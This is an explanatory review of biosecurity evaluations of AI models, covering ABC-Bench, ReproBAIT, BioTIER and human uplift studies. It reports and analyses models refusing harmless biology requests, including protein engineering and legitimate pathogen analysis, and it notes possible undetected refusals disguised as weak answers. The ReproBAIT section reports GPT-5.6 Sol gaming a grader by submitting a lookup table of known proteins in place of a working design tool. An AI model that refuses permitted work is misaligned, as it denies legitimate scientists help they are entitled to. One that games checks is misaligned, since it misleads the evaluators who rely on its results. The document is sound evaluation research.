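Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work with DNA, and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours for each task, earned $200 for finishing it, and could not use AI. Together they spent 175 hours on the three tasks. The nine who received scores on the robot task averaged 0.20.

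In the fragment design task, the agent or expert divides a long DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier can make and that will join up correctly. A program checks the pieces. Each model attempted each task ten times:

| | Robot task | Fragment design | Fragment design attempts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 52% |
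| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 28% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0% |
| Human experts | 0.20 | 0.33 | n/a |

Two models scored perfectly on the robot task in all ten runs, so that task can no longer separate the best models. Some scores also varied widely between runs. GPT-5.4's mean of 0.73 has a standard error of 0.12, which implies that its scores varied almost as much as if every run had scored either 0 or 1. Claude Opus 4.6 was much more consistent.

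The experts' low score partly reflects the format. Biologists normally design fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand. Liu and colleagues corrected simple slips such as bad indentation before scoring, but still found coding errors in several submissions. They suspect that early feedback would have helped the experts spend their time better on later tasks.

The experts used an older version of the prompt, with more hints about the method and slightly different equipment. The hints probably helped them, which would make the models' lead more impressive, but the different equipment makes the comparison less exact. At least one expert scored above 0.57 on the robot task, nearly three times the average. The results show that models are better than many PhD biologists at turning a known procedure into code. Skilled laboratory programmers would be harder to beat. The Scale AI and SecureBio study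 gives scores for novices.

### Three assemblies in a real laboratory

A simulator can check the robot's movements, but not whether the DNA would join. Liu and colleagues therefore tried the procedure in a laboratory, using programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high. DNA sequencing confirmed the correct product in all three experiments. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* dates this work to June 2025, so the model was much older than the best ones in the table.

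The laboratory runs confirm that a model can program a robot to assemble DNA. However, they used a newer robot, the OpenTrons Flex, and a different kit from the simulated task, so they aren't a direct check on the accuracy of the simulator's scores.

A human assistant still had to give the model the kit's instructions, photograph the robot's deck with a webcam, and tell the model which wells held which liquids and how concentrated the DNA was. The assistant also loaded each program onto the robot and copied any error messages back to the model. Most errors involved wrong names for plates or wrong commands for the robot's gripper, and the model consistently fixed them after seeing the message once. When a program loaded without errors, the assistant ran it unchanged.

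The model succeeded more often in the laboratory than in the simulator. Liu and colleagues suggest that it did not always check its work thoroughly in the simulated task, whereas in the laboratory it kept receiving error messages until the program was ready to run. If so, some of the improvement came from the assistant's persistence in copying error messages to the model, which takes no knowledge of biology.

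The sample is also small. With three successes in three attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to about 29%. Without a comparison group, the experiment can't show whether the assistant would have done just as well with the manual alone.

More recent systems also depend on people. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents plan DNA experiments and coordinate the instruments. People built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, refilled supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Someone using AutoDNA might need little expertise, but only because other people had already supplied it.

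### Harmless DNA as a proxy

The laboratory runs used the control DNA that comes with the kit. Manufacturers supply it so that customers can check that the kit works, so it is unusually easy to assemble. Longer or more repetitive DNA is generally harder to assemble, whether or not it is dangerous. A harmless sequence could therefore be easier or harder to assemble than a dangerous one, and a good substitute would need to match the dangerous sequence in length and repetitiveness.

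A model may also be less likely to refuse a task that uses a harmless sequence. A high score on the control DNA would then overstate the help an attacker could get from the same model with its safeguards on, even if the score accurately measured the model's ability.

The tasks cover only some of the steps that matter. Agents can do all three largely by writing code, and each task sets a clear goal. Real research also involves deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different benchmark from LAB-Bench, tested this with 20 decisions from real laboratory records. The best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. An agent could therefore do very well on ABC-Bench and still be poor at running a project.

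OpenAI's BioBasicsBench covers another missing skill, interpreting the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that ordinary experiments produce. Other tests link more steps together. For example, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms.

SecureBio calls ABC-Bench a "narrow slice" of the abilities needed to acquire and use a dangerous pathogen, and says the results do not show that AI has definitively made bioweapons easier to develop. Liu and colleagues still suggest tiered access to AI help with fragment design and laboratory robots. That seems a lot to restrict based on these two tasks, since it would affect ordinary laboratories every day.

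### Refusals as a measurement problem

ABC-Bench leaves refused attempts out of its scores. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on fragment design therefore describes only the 42% of attempts that it did not refuse. Suppose a model refuses a share $r$ of a test and averages $s$ on the rest. Its average on the whole test, had it answered everything, would have been somewhere between

$$(1-r)s \quad \text{and} \quad (1-r)s + r$$

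For Claude Opus 4.6, that range is 0.42 to 1.00. The lower figure assumes the model would have failed every attempt it refused, and the upper figure assumes it would have succeeded at all of them. For Claude Opus 4, the range is roughly 0.34 to 0.86.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused nothing and scored 0.96, above the top of Claude Opus 4's range. Recorded refusals alone can't explain that gap. Claude Opus 4 may have been worse at the task, or some of its weak answers may have been undetected refusals. The researchers counted an attempt as a refusal if the developer's system blocked it, or if the agent cited safety concerns and gave a partial answer or none. A deliberately incomplete answer that didn't mention safety would have counted as a failure.

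Refusals can also depend on how a test presents the task. *Same Biology, Different Scores* found that giving models a tool interface caused refusals that did not occur without the tools.

One remedy is to ask the agent for its reasons. In part of *BioSecBench-Refusal*, the agent must accept or refuse a task and choose its reasons from a fixed list. Refusing a hazardous task counts as correct only if at least one reason matches a human reviewer's, so an agent gets less credit for refusing just because it saw an alarming word. But the agent can also infer from the question that the task may raise a concern, so it may behave differently than it would with an ordinary user.

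### ReproBAIT: rebuilding biological software

Agents may also be able to build the specialist software that biologists use. Some developers restrict access to such software because it is dual-use. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that this protection would weaken if an agent could rebuild a restricted tool from a public description.

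AISI and SecureBio built *ReproBAIT* to measure this ability. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) chose three general-purpose design tools for their range of difficulty and purpose, not as harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. The tools still act as proxies, because the concern is about restricted tools and two of the three are already free to download.

Each agent had training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, no internet access, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. Its score, called fidelity, is the rebuilt tool's result as a percentage of the original's on the same measure. These are the averages of three attempts with the full paper:

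| | Closed-source molecule designer | ProteinMPNN (protein sequences) | RFdiffusion3 (protein structures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

An agent can score well on an automatically graded task without doing what the task asks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.6% on RFdiffusion3 by submitting a lookup table of known proteins instead of a working design tool. The test checked whether the structures were realistic, and known proteins are. Claude Opus 5's best attempt with the paper reached 60%, but almost none of its proteins contained sheets, a common structural feature present in 98 of the original tool's 100 samples. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found both problems by looking beyond the main score, and concluded that no agent had clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3.

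The failures are hard to interpret too. The original RFdiffusion3 training code also scored zero under the same 12-hour limit, so the task may have been nearly impossible in that time. Claude Fable 5 refused the work, so its ability was not tested.

The agents may have succeeded on ProteinMPNN partly from memory. A language model that reviewed their records found signs of recalled details in 17 of 24 attempts, compared with 3 of 24 for the closed-source tool, whose code has never been public. Every agent roughly matched the closed-source tool on the main measure, but that measure only covered whether the molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would be useful. Attempts at this tool cost about $13 each on average.

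Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code does not by itself guarantee control over what a tool can do. But their agents started with suitable training data, which a developer worried about misuse could also withhold.

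## BioTIER: telling routine help from dangerous help

ABC-Bench can show that a model is able to program a laboratory robot, but not whether the model should do so for anyone who asks. SecureBio's BioTIER (Biological Targeted Information for Exclusion and Refusal), which appeared in July 2026, tries to address this gap. It sorts requests about biology by how much harm an answer could do, then tests whether models refuse the hazardous requests and answer the harmless ones.

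A benchmark needs to test both whether a model refuses dangerous requests and whether it helps with routine ones, such as a student's questions, because a model could pass the first test by refusing everything or the second by answering everything.

### Three tiers of request

The bank vault comparison from WMDP also applies here. Anyone may ask how combination locks work. A locksmith may need help opening a safe whose owner has lost the combination, but should first prove that they are a locksmith. Nobody should get help opening a particular bank's vault.

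| BioTIER tier | What it covers | Who should get an answer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A very narrow set of the most dangerous topics | No ordinary user | 249 |
| Biomedical DURC | Research with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists | 149 |
| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions close to the line | Everyone | 144 |

DURC stands for "dual-use research of concern", a standard term in science policy. The harmless tier has 24 themes with six prompts each. Fourteen themes cover ordinary subjects such as biochemistry and cell biology. The other ten cover general or widely known information about sensitive subjects, such as how epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease.

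WMDP also used three levels of hazard, but it published questions only from the middle one. BioTIER has prompts from every tier, but the risk is reduced because testing whether a model refuses a dangerous question doesn't require writing down the correct answer. The prompts are still sensitive, because questions alone can be an information hazard.

The mix of prompts does not reflect how often people ask each kind of question. Marshall and colleagues describe the most dangerous knowledge as a tiny fraction of biology, yet 46% of the test's prompts concern it. A score therefore can't show what share of real users a model would wrongly refuse.

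### Writing and marking the prompts

Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote all 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review, and the reviewers had to agree before it entered the test. The team then used language models to look for gaps in coverage and wrote more prompts to fill them. They varied the length, tone and directness of the prompts so that a model could not do well just by reacting to alarming words.

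The harmless prompts still tend to be shorter, less detailed and more conceptual than the hazardous ones. Marshall and colleagues say this is mainly because questions close to the hazardous ones are harmless only when they stay general. But a model could get many prompts right in all three tiers by refusing long, practical requests, without recognising any danger. Detailed questions about ordinary laboratory techniques would expose this shortcut, but the benchmark has only six prompts on that theme.

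Each model received every prompt ten times, because a model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. The models had no tools and gave one reply per run. Requests blocked by the developer's filter counted as refusals. Otherwise, a jury of three smaller models (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) voted on whether the reply contained the substantive content that the prompt asked for. All three agreed on about 96% of the replies they judged.

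The jury doesn't consider accuracy when deciding whether a response is an answer or a refusal. Suppose a student asks how much 10x buffer to add to a 50-microlitre reaction. "Use 50 microlitres" counts as an answer, even though it is ten times too much. The correct amount followed by a page of warnings also counts as an answer. A general explanation of what buffers do counts as a refusal because it doesn't give the amount.

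A model that answered every hazardous prompt with nonsense would therefore get the same score as one that gave expert advice. Marshall and colleagues call the score an upper bound on access to information and do not treat it as a measure of uplift. They plan to grade the quality of answers too, which may be difficult to automate. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested whether models from three families could judge how much relevant information an answer contained after controlled edits, and none met the standards set in advance.

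### What SecureBio keeps private

SecureBio does not publish the full set of prompts. It considers requests for the data from organisations with a track record in AI safety research, and developers can apply to test their models. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, includes BioTIER results.

Sharing the test with developers risks contamination, because a developer could train a model to refuse these particular prompts without making it better at recognising danger. SecureBio therefore holds some prompts back. If a model does much better on the shared prompts than on the held-out ones, it has probably been trained on the shared ones.

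Marshall and colleagues also withhold the name of the theme on which models did worst. For each of the four strictest models, this theme accounted for more than 40% of the hazardous prompts the model usually answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Naming the theme would show attackers where safeguards are weakest.

Marshall and colleagues call this theme a blind spot. They may be right, but the fact that nearly every developer's model answers these questions could also mean that developers consider them less dangerous than SecureBio's experts do. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct without knowing the theme.

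### The trade-off across 52 models

Between April and June 2026, SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers. Individual models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of hazardous prompts. Results for harmless prompts varied much less, and most models answered more than 98% of them.

The models that refused hazardous prompts most often also refused harmless ones most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on hazardous prompts, at 96.4%, and lowest on harmless prompts, at 76.3%, which means it refused about 34 of the 144 harmless prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95.5% and 78.7%. With so few harmless prompts, a score near 76% has a margin of error of about seven points, so these two models may be equally prone to over-refusal.

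Marshall and colleagues attribute most of this over-refusal to difficulty near the line. Their breakdown of the 33 harmless prompts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in at least seven of ten runs mostly supports them:

| Harmless prompts | Total | Refused by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the line | 60 | 23 | 38% |
| Ordinary biology | 84 | 10 | 12% |

A 12% refusal rate for ordinary biology is still high, because harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If one request in 1,000 were hazardous, a model that refused 12% of the others would refuse about 120 harmless requests for every hazardous one it received. The ten refusals included three of the six prompts on protein engineering, a field that produces many medicines.

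One way to combine the two results is to subtract one refusal rate from the other. Mahato calls this difference selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{hazardous share refused} - \text{harmless share refused}$$

A model that refused requests at random would have a selectivity of about zero, however often it refused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of hazardous prompts and 23.7% of harmless ones, so its selectivity is 72.7 points. In SecureBio's May test, Grok 4.20 refused 80.2% of hazardous prompts and less than 5% of harmless ones, for a selectivity of at least 75 points.

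By this measure, Grok 4.20 separated the two groups slightly better, but it also answered about 79 of the 398 hazardous prompts, compared with about 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Selectivity gives dangerous answers and unnecessary refusals equal weight, but a developer who thinks that one dangerous answer could contribute to a catastrophe would reasonably accept many unnecessary refusals to prevent such an answer.

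Over-refusal rates also depend on which harmless questions a test contains. On a different set of legitimate biology questions, Mahato found that Anthropic's system blocked 32.0% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33.1% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Two models from other developers had no such blocks. Mahato points out that a company building a product on one of the Claude models can't fix this with better safeguards of its own, because the blocked requests never reach those safeguards.

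LatchBio's *we can detect new pathogens in days* shows how over-refusal can make a model less useful. On a benchmark of legitimate pathogen analysis, Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate, 50.3%, when LatchBio left out refusals. Counting refusals as failures lowered its score to 42.3%, behind Grok 4.6 at 44.1%. The drop implies that Claude Opus 5 refused roughly one attempt in six. A laboratory trying to identify a new disease would care more about the lower score.

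### Refusals change after release

On 2 July 2026, SecureBio retested four of the models with the same prompts and marking. Only five to eight weeks had passed since their first tests, but three had changed substantially:

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused in May | Hazardous prompts refused in July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
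| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro moved from last of the four to second. None of the four changed by more than about two points on harmless prompts, so Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter about hazardous requests with almost no effect on ordinary users.

The changes probably came from the systems around the models. Developers can screen requests with a separate filter, which may block a request before the model processes it. In May, every refusal from Gemini 3.1 Pro came from the model itself. By July, nearly all came from a filter, which suggests that Google had added a filter or made an existing one stricter. Developers can change a filter at any time without releasing a new model.

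SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes two changes it had found by November. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the 144 harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing around 99% of hazardous prompts. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of hazardous prompts in early October but about 80% a month later. SecureBio traced both changes to the developers' filters. Results for most other models were steady.

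Claude Opus 5.5 was far stricter than any of the 52 models in the original study, even after the improvement. Anthropic said in November that it had continued to reduce false alarms from its filters, which fits SecureBio's results.

The safeguards a developer reports at release may therefore have changed a few weeks later. SecureBio also ran its original comparison of 52 models over more than two months, so drift between test dates may explain part of the difference between two models' scores.

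### Sorting by what an answer adds

BioTIER's tiers depend mainly on the subject of a request. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) instead propose asking what an answer would add to information that is already easy to find. They accept that a model could still help by finding the same information much faster.

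The framework's first test set covers only bacteria. Experts and non-experts wrote nearly 3,000 questions, and the team removed any that people could easily answer without AI, along with questions about terrorism in general. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, describe how the team collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts and reduced them to 1,010. They removed duplicates and checked whether each prompt could reveal an advantage over ordinary search. A prompt could qualify for any of four reasons:

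- The information might not be on the web at all.
- The question was too complex for a simple search and needed further analysis.
- The information was probably available, but collecting it could take hours.
- Ordinary search gave a wrong answer.

A question that passes this filter is not necessarily dangerous, so experts also have to judge the answers. In a pilot study, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues gave one model's answers to 15 specialists in biology, biosecurity and the behaviour of terrorist groups (*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, 2025). The specialists rated each answer's accuracy, completeness and potential harm to the public out of ten. They also rated its novelty and how likely a user would be to accept it.

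| Rating | Answers scoring at least 6 | Answers scoring at least 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Potential harm | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three | 10.0% | 1.0% |

Most answers were accurate, but only a tenth met even the lower threshold on all three ratings. Many accurate answers were too incomplete to act on, or caused experts little concern. BioTIER would count an incomplete answer the same as a complete one, so its scores could greatly exaggerate how much useful help a permissive model gives.

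The result also depends on how the ratings are combined. If an answer counts when it is either potentially harmful or both accurate and complete, the share at the lower threshold rises from 10.0% to 47.6%. Ackerman and colleagues treat these figures as lower and upper bounds on the risk. Both figures are based on experts' opinions of written answers that nobody in the pilot tried to use.

Like BioTIER, this test set has no answer key. Ackerman and colleagues argue that this makes it safer to name real pathogens instead of using harmless substitutes. They prefer real pathogens because the published literature on dangerous organisms differs from the literature on harmless ones, and a model trained on both may not be equally good at both. This is a fair objection to every proxy that replaces a dangerous organism with a safe one. Naming real pathogens also makes the test's contents more sensitive.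 The team restricts its ordered list of an attacker's tasks to vetted users because the list could serve as a blueprint.

Sorting by added value is difficult partly because how easy information is to find depends on who is looking. An expert may find in minutes what a beginner would never recognise as relevant. Ackerman and colleagues also acknowledge that an unskilled attacker and a harmless beginner might ask identical questions. Their method can show where a model's help adds value, but someone still has to decide who should receive that help.

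### When the wording looks harmless

Both methods assume that a request reveals what the person wants. *BioSecBench-Refusal* includes cases where it doesn't, because the hazard is in an attached file and becomes clear only when an agent analyses the data. It mixes these invented tasks with routine ones, each of which must be a task that would have been relevant to a published study.

The 16 configurations tested each combined a model with the software that runs it as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Selectivity was below zero for nearly every configuration, meaning that it refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. On BioTIER, by contrast, the strictest models refused hazardous prompts far more often than harmless ones.

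The most likely explanation is that BioTIER's hazards are in the text of the request, where a filter can detect them. The hazardous tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* mostly lack the alarming words common in the routine ones, and a filter that reads only the request can't detect a hazard in a file. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model declined only another 4%.

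Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. The designers take this as a sign that the same surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone is weak evidence for that, because it would also appear if some configurations were stricter than others about everything. The higher refusal rate for routine tasks than for hazardous ones is better evidence, because a configuration that recognised the hidden hazards should refuse the hazardous tasks more often.

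Letting the model examine the data may help it recognize hazardous tasks. When the researchers asked agents to judge whether a task was safe rather than carry it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of hazardous tasks, up from 13%. The improvement was small, and filters blocked so many requests that few runs were left to measure it.

The two benchmarks may also differ on which requests are acceptable. Many of the routine tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* are dual-use, and some might belong in BioTIER's middle tier. Refusing such a task would count as over-refusal in *BioSecBench-Refusal* but as correct behaviour in BioTIER. *BioSecBench-Refusal* acknowledges that there is no single right refusal rate, and that a public chatbot and a restricted service for verified scientists should have different standards.

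### Access for verified researchers

BioTIER's middle tier depends on developers being able to tell who is a scientist. Marshall and colleagues recommend opening it to verified researchers whose institutions oversee their work. They also recommend removing the most dangerous material from training data and refusing requests for it from everyone except specially vetted people who check that the removal worked. Prompts about officially controlled pathogens and toxins carry an extra tag, so developers could restrict them even for verified users.

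Other fields verify people through their institutions, but Marshall and colleagues say that nobody has done this systematically for AI and biosecurity. Researchers might share their login details, and impostors might fake an affiliation. Institutions also differ in how closely they supervise research and how well they can monitor it. Even a perfect identity check wouldn't reveal whether a real scientist has bad intentions.

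BioTIER's main score assumes that no such access exists. The benchmark tests models as an ordinary user would see them and counts every answer to a middle-tier prompt as a failure. Its over-refusal figures cover only the 144 harmless prompts, so they don't reflect the harm to legitimate scientists when a model refuses middle-tier prompts.

For a verified scientist, the ideal model would refuse all 249 prompts in the top tier and answer all 149 in the middle one. Its combined score would be 249/398, or about 63%, lower than GPT-5.5's score in May. A developer that offers verified access would need to test each kind of account separately and report a separate score for each of the two hazardous tiers.

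## The Scale AI and SecureBio study: novices working on a computer

People may be unable to use a good answer from a model. The model's score when tested alone may therefore overstate what people achieve with it, because they have to describe the problem, judge the reply and do the rest of the work themselves. The score may also understate what they achieve, because they can ask follow-up questions, compare several models and check doubtful answers elsewhere. Uplift studies can show which effect is larger.

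### Two studies from 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND, a US research institute, had 12 teams of three people play attackers. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed language models. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks on a written plan. Experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility $b$ and operational feasibility $o$, and the overall score was the geometric mean, $\sqrt{b \times o}$. This penalises lopsided plans, since scores of 8 and 2 give 4, whereas an ordinary average would give 5.

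Plans made with a model averaged 3.30, slightly worse than the 3.52 for plans made without one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). With so few teams, the margin of error was about one point either way, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. One of the models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's members probably mattered more than its access to a model.

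OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Everyone wrote answers to five tasks, which were marked out of ten by graders who did not know who had used GPT-4. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. The experts' larger gain may not be due to their expertise, because they had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, while the students had the ordinary one.

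Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The more differences researchers test, the more likely one of them is to look significant by luck, so each needs stronger evidence. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy alone would have been significant without the correction. Walsh (2024) reports that critics objected to the correction, and adds that the same differences could have been significant with more participants. The critics have a point, because the correction guards against false alarms, and missing a real danger is a more serious error in a safety test. OpenAI made much the same argument.

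Participants in both studies worked on parts of an attack, which made the studies themselves an information hazard. OpenAI gave each task a different subject so that nobody could combine the answers. It also limited the number of participants, partly because every repeat of the study would expose more people to sensitive information.

### Existing benchmarks as tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a safer approach, which was to give people questions from benchmarks that already existed. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, ran the study with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. They used eight sets of tasks:

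| Set | Number of tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | 1 | 13 hours |
| World Class Biology | 20 | 6 hours |
| ABC-Bench | 3 | 5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 4 hours |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 1.5 hours |

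Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions, World Class Biology requires short written answers to research problems, and Long-Form Virology is a six-part design exercise.

Someone who answers a series of unrelated questions never puts together an attack plan, and the designers of VCT had already left out the virology they considered most hazardous. Scale AI adds that the study took place entirely on computers, so anyone who learned something from it would still have to put it into practice. Existing benchmarks also made it possible to compare novices with experts and with models working alone, because several came with expert scores and the researchers could also run models on them alone.

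Using benchmark questions makes the study less realistic. The questions supply details that a novice might not know to mention, as they do when models take VCT alone. They are also independent, so a participant who fails one can still succeed at the next, whereas a failed step in a project can stop everything after it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability of interest or only a narrow stand-in that is easy to score. A study with weak construct validity can show that people scored higher with AI but not that they became more capable. The Scale AI and SecureBio study uses quite a narrow stand-in. It measures how well novices answer expert questions, which is only part of what an attacker would need to do.

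### Ten people who alternated and 47 who did not

Novices in the study were people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through the six sets of written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person's results with a model could be compared with their own results without one. This prevents differences in ability between groups from affecting the comparison, but something a participant learned from a model on one task could help them on a later task without one.

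The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They did the coding tasks in ABC-Bench and Long-Form Virology, typically one task each. The researchers randomly assigned each person to work with or without models.

Participants with access to AI models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The others could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries in the search results. Every 30 minutes, everyone submitted their best guess and rated their confidence.

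Participants reported their own backgrounds, and not all of them were complete beginners. One participant wrote in their notes on a LAB-Bench task that they had drawn on past laboratory work. Some also had experience testing language models, so they may have used the models better than an ordinary novice would.

### Four times as accurate, from a low start

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, even by the strict significance threshold of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new causal claims.

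However, 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a risk ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% success rate means odds of 5/95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or a success rate of about 18%. In the study's own adjusted figures, the success rate rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the risk ratio is closer to 3.5, and more than four in five answers were still wrong.

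A low starting score makes a large ratio easier to reach. These are the sets for which the study gives average scores in both conditions:

| | Internet alone | With models | Ratio | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 |
| ABC-Bench (fragment design) | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 |

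VCT has the highest ratio but a much smaller gain than fragment design. Its ratio is high because novices without models got only 5.1% right, barely more than the 3% that blind guessing would give on questions with five statements. A few answers could also change the ratio substantially. Two participants attempted each of the 60 VCT questions. If one of each pair worked without models, 5.1% is about three right answers, and three more would have halved the ratio to about 2.7.

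The gain looks real. On the three sets with all-or-nothing marking, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements a participant would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. Novices with models were closer than those without at every checkpoint, so the strict marking did not create the difference.

Long-Form Virology was the only set where models gave no advantage, probably because the researchers gave participants the main scientific paper they needed. If so, much of the benefit elsewhere may have come from finding the right information quickly. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the instructions accidentally left out part of the task. Scale AI says the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks, but participants with models did no better on the longest task. Both groups scored zero on one of the three ABC-Bench tasks.

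### The comparison with experts

Four of the sets had expert scores, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. For example, the novices scored 27.7% on VCT, compared with 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on HPCT, compared with 31.0%. Experts scored higher on MBCT, at 32.5% compared with 25.3% for the novices.

This comparison favours the novices because they had up to an hour and a half for each question, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes. An expert with three times as long might have checked a half-remembered detail or found a relevant paper.

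The leads are also small for the amount of data. With at most 120 novice answers on VCT, the novices' score has a margin of error from chance alone of at least eight points, larger than their 5.5-point lead. The evidence that models helped novices is much stronger than the evidence that novices with models outperformed experts.

### Why models alone often did better

A novice who copied a good model's answers would get that model's score. On several sets, participants did worse than this:

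| | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| MBCT | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| HPCT | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

On MBCT, the best model working alone scored nearly twice as high as people who had access to several models. Part of this gap comes from the choice of model, because researchers identify the best one by marking the answers, while participants had to choose without seeing any marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular model, received only a third of the messages.

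People also changed or rejected good answers. Of the participants with models, 83% tried to verify what a model told them, and about half said they were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking an answer can lower a score if the person checking knows much less than the model. Even when completely confident, participants averaged only about 45% with models and 35% without, so their confidence was a poor guide to which answers to keep.

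The benefit of a model can also disappear when people use it for medical advice. In a larger trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain them. Models working alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group that mostly relied on web searches or what they already knew.

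Some of the loss occurred because people left out symptoms. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, and the opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. More of the loss came when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were right, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

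Participants in the Scale AI study could paste a whole question into a model, so leaving out details probably hurt their results less than it did in the medical trial. A novice whose real experiment had failed would have no finished question to paste, so leaving out details might hurt their results as much as it did in that trial.

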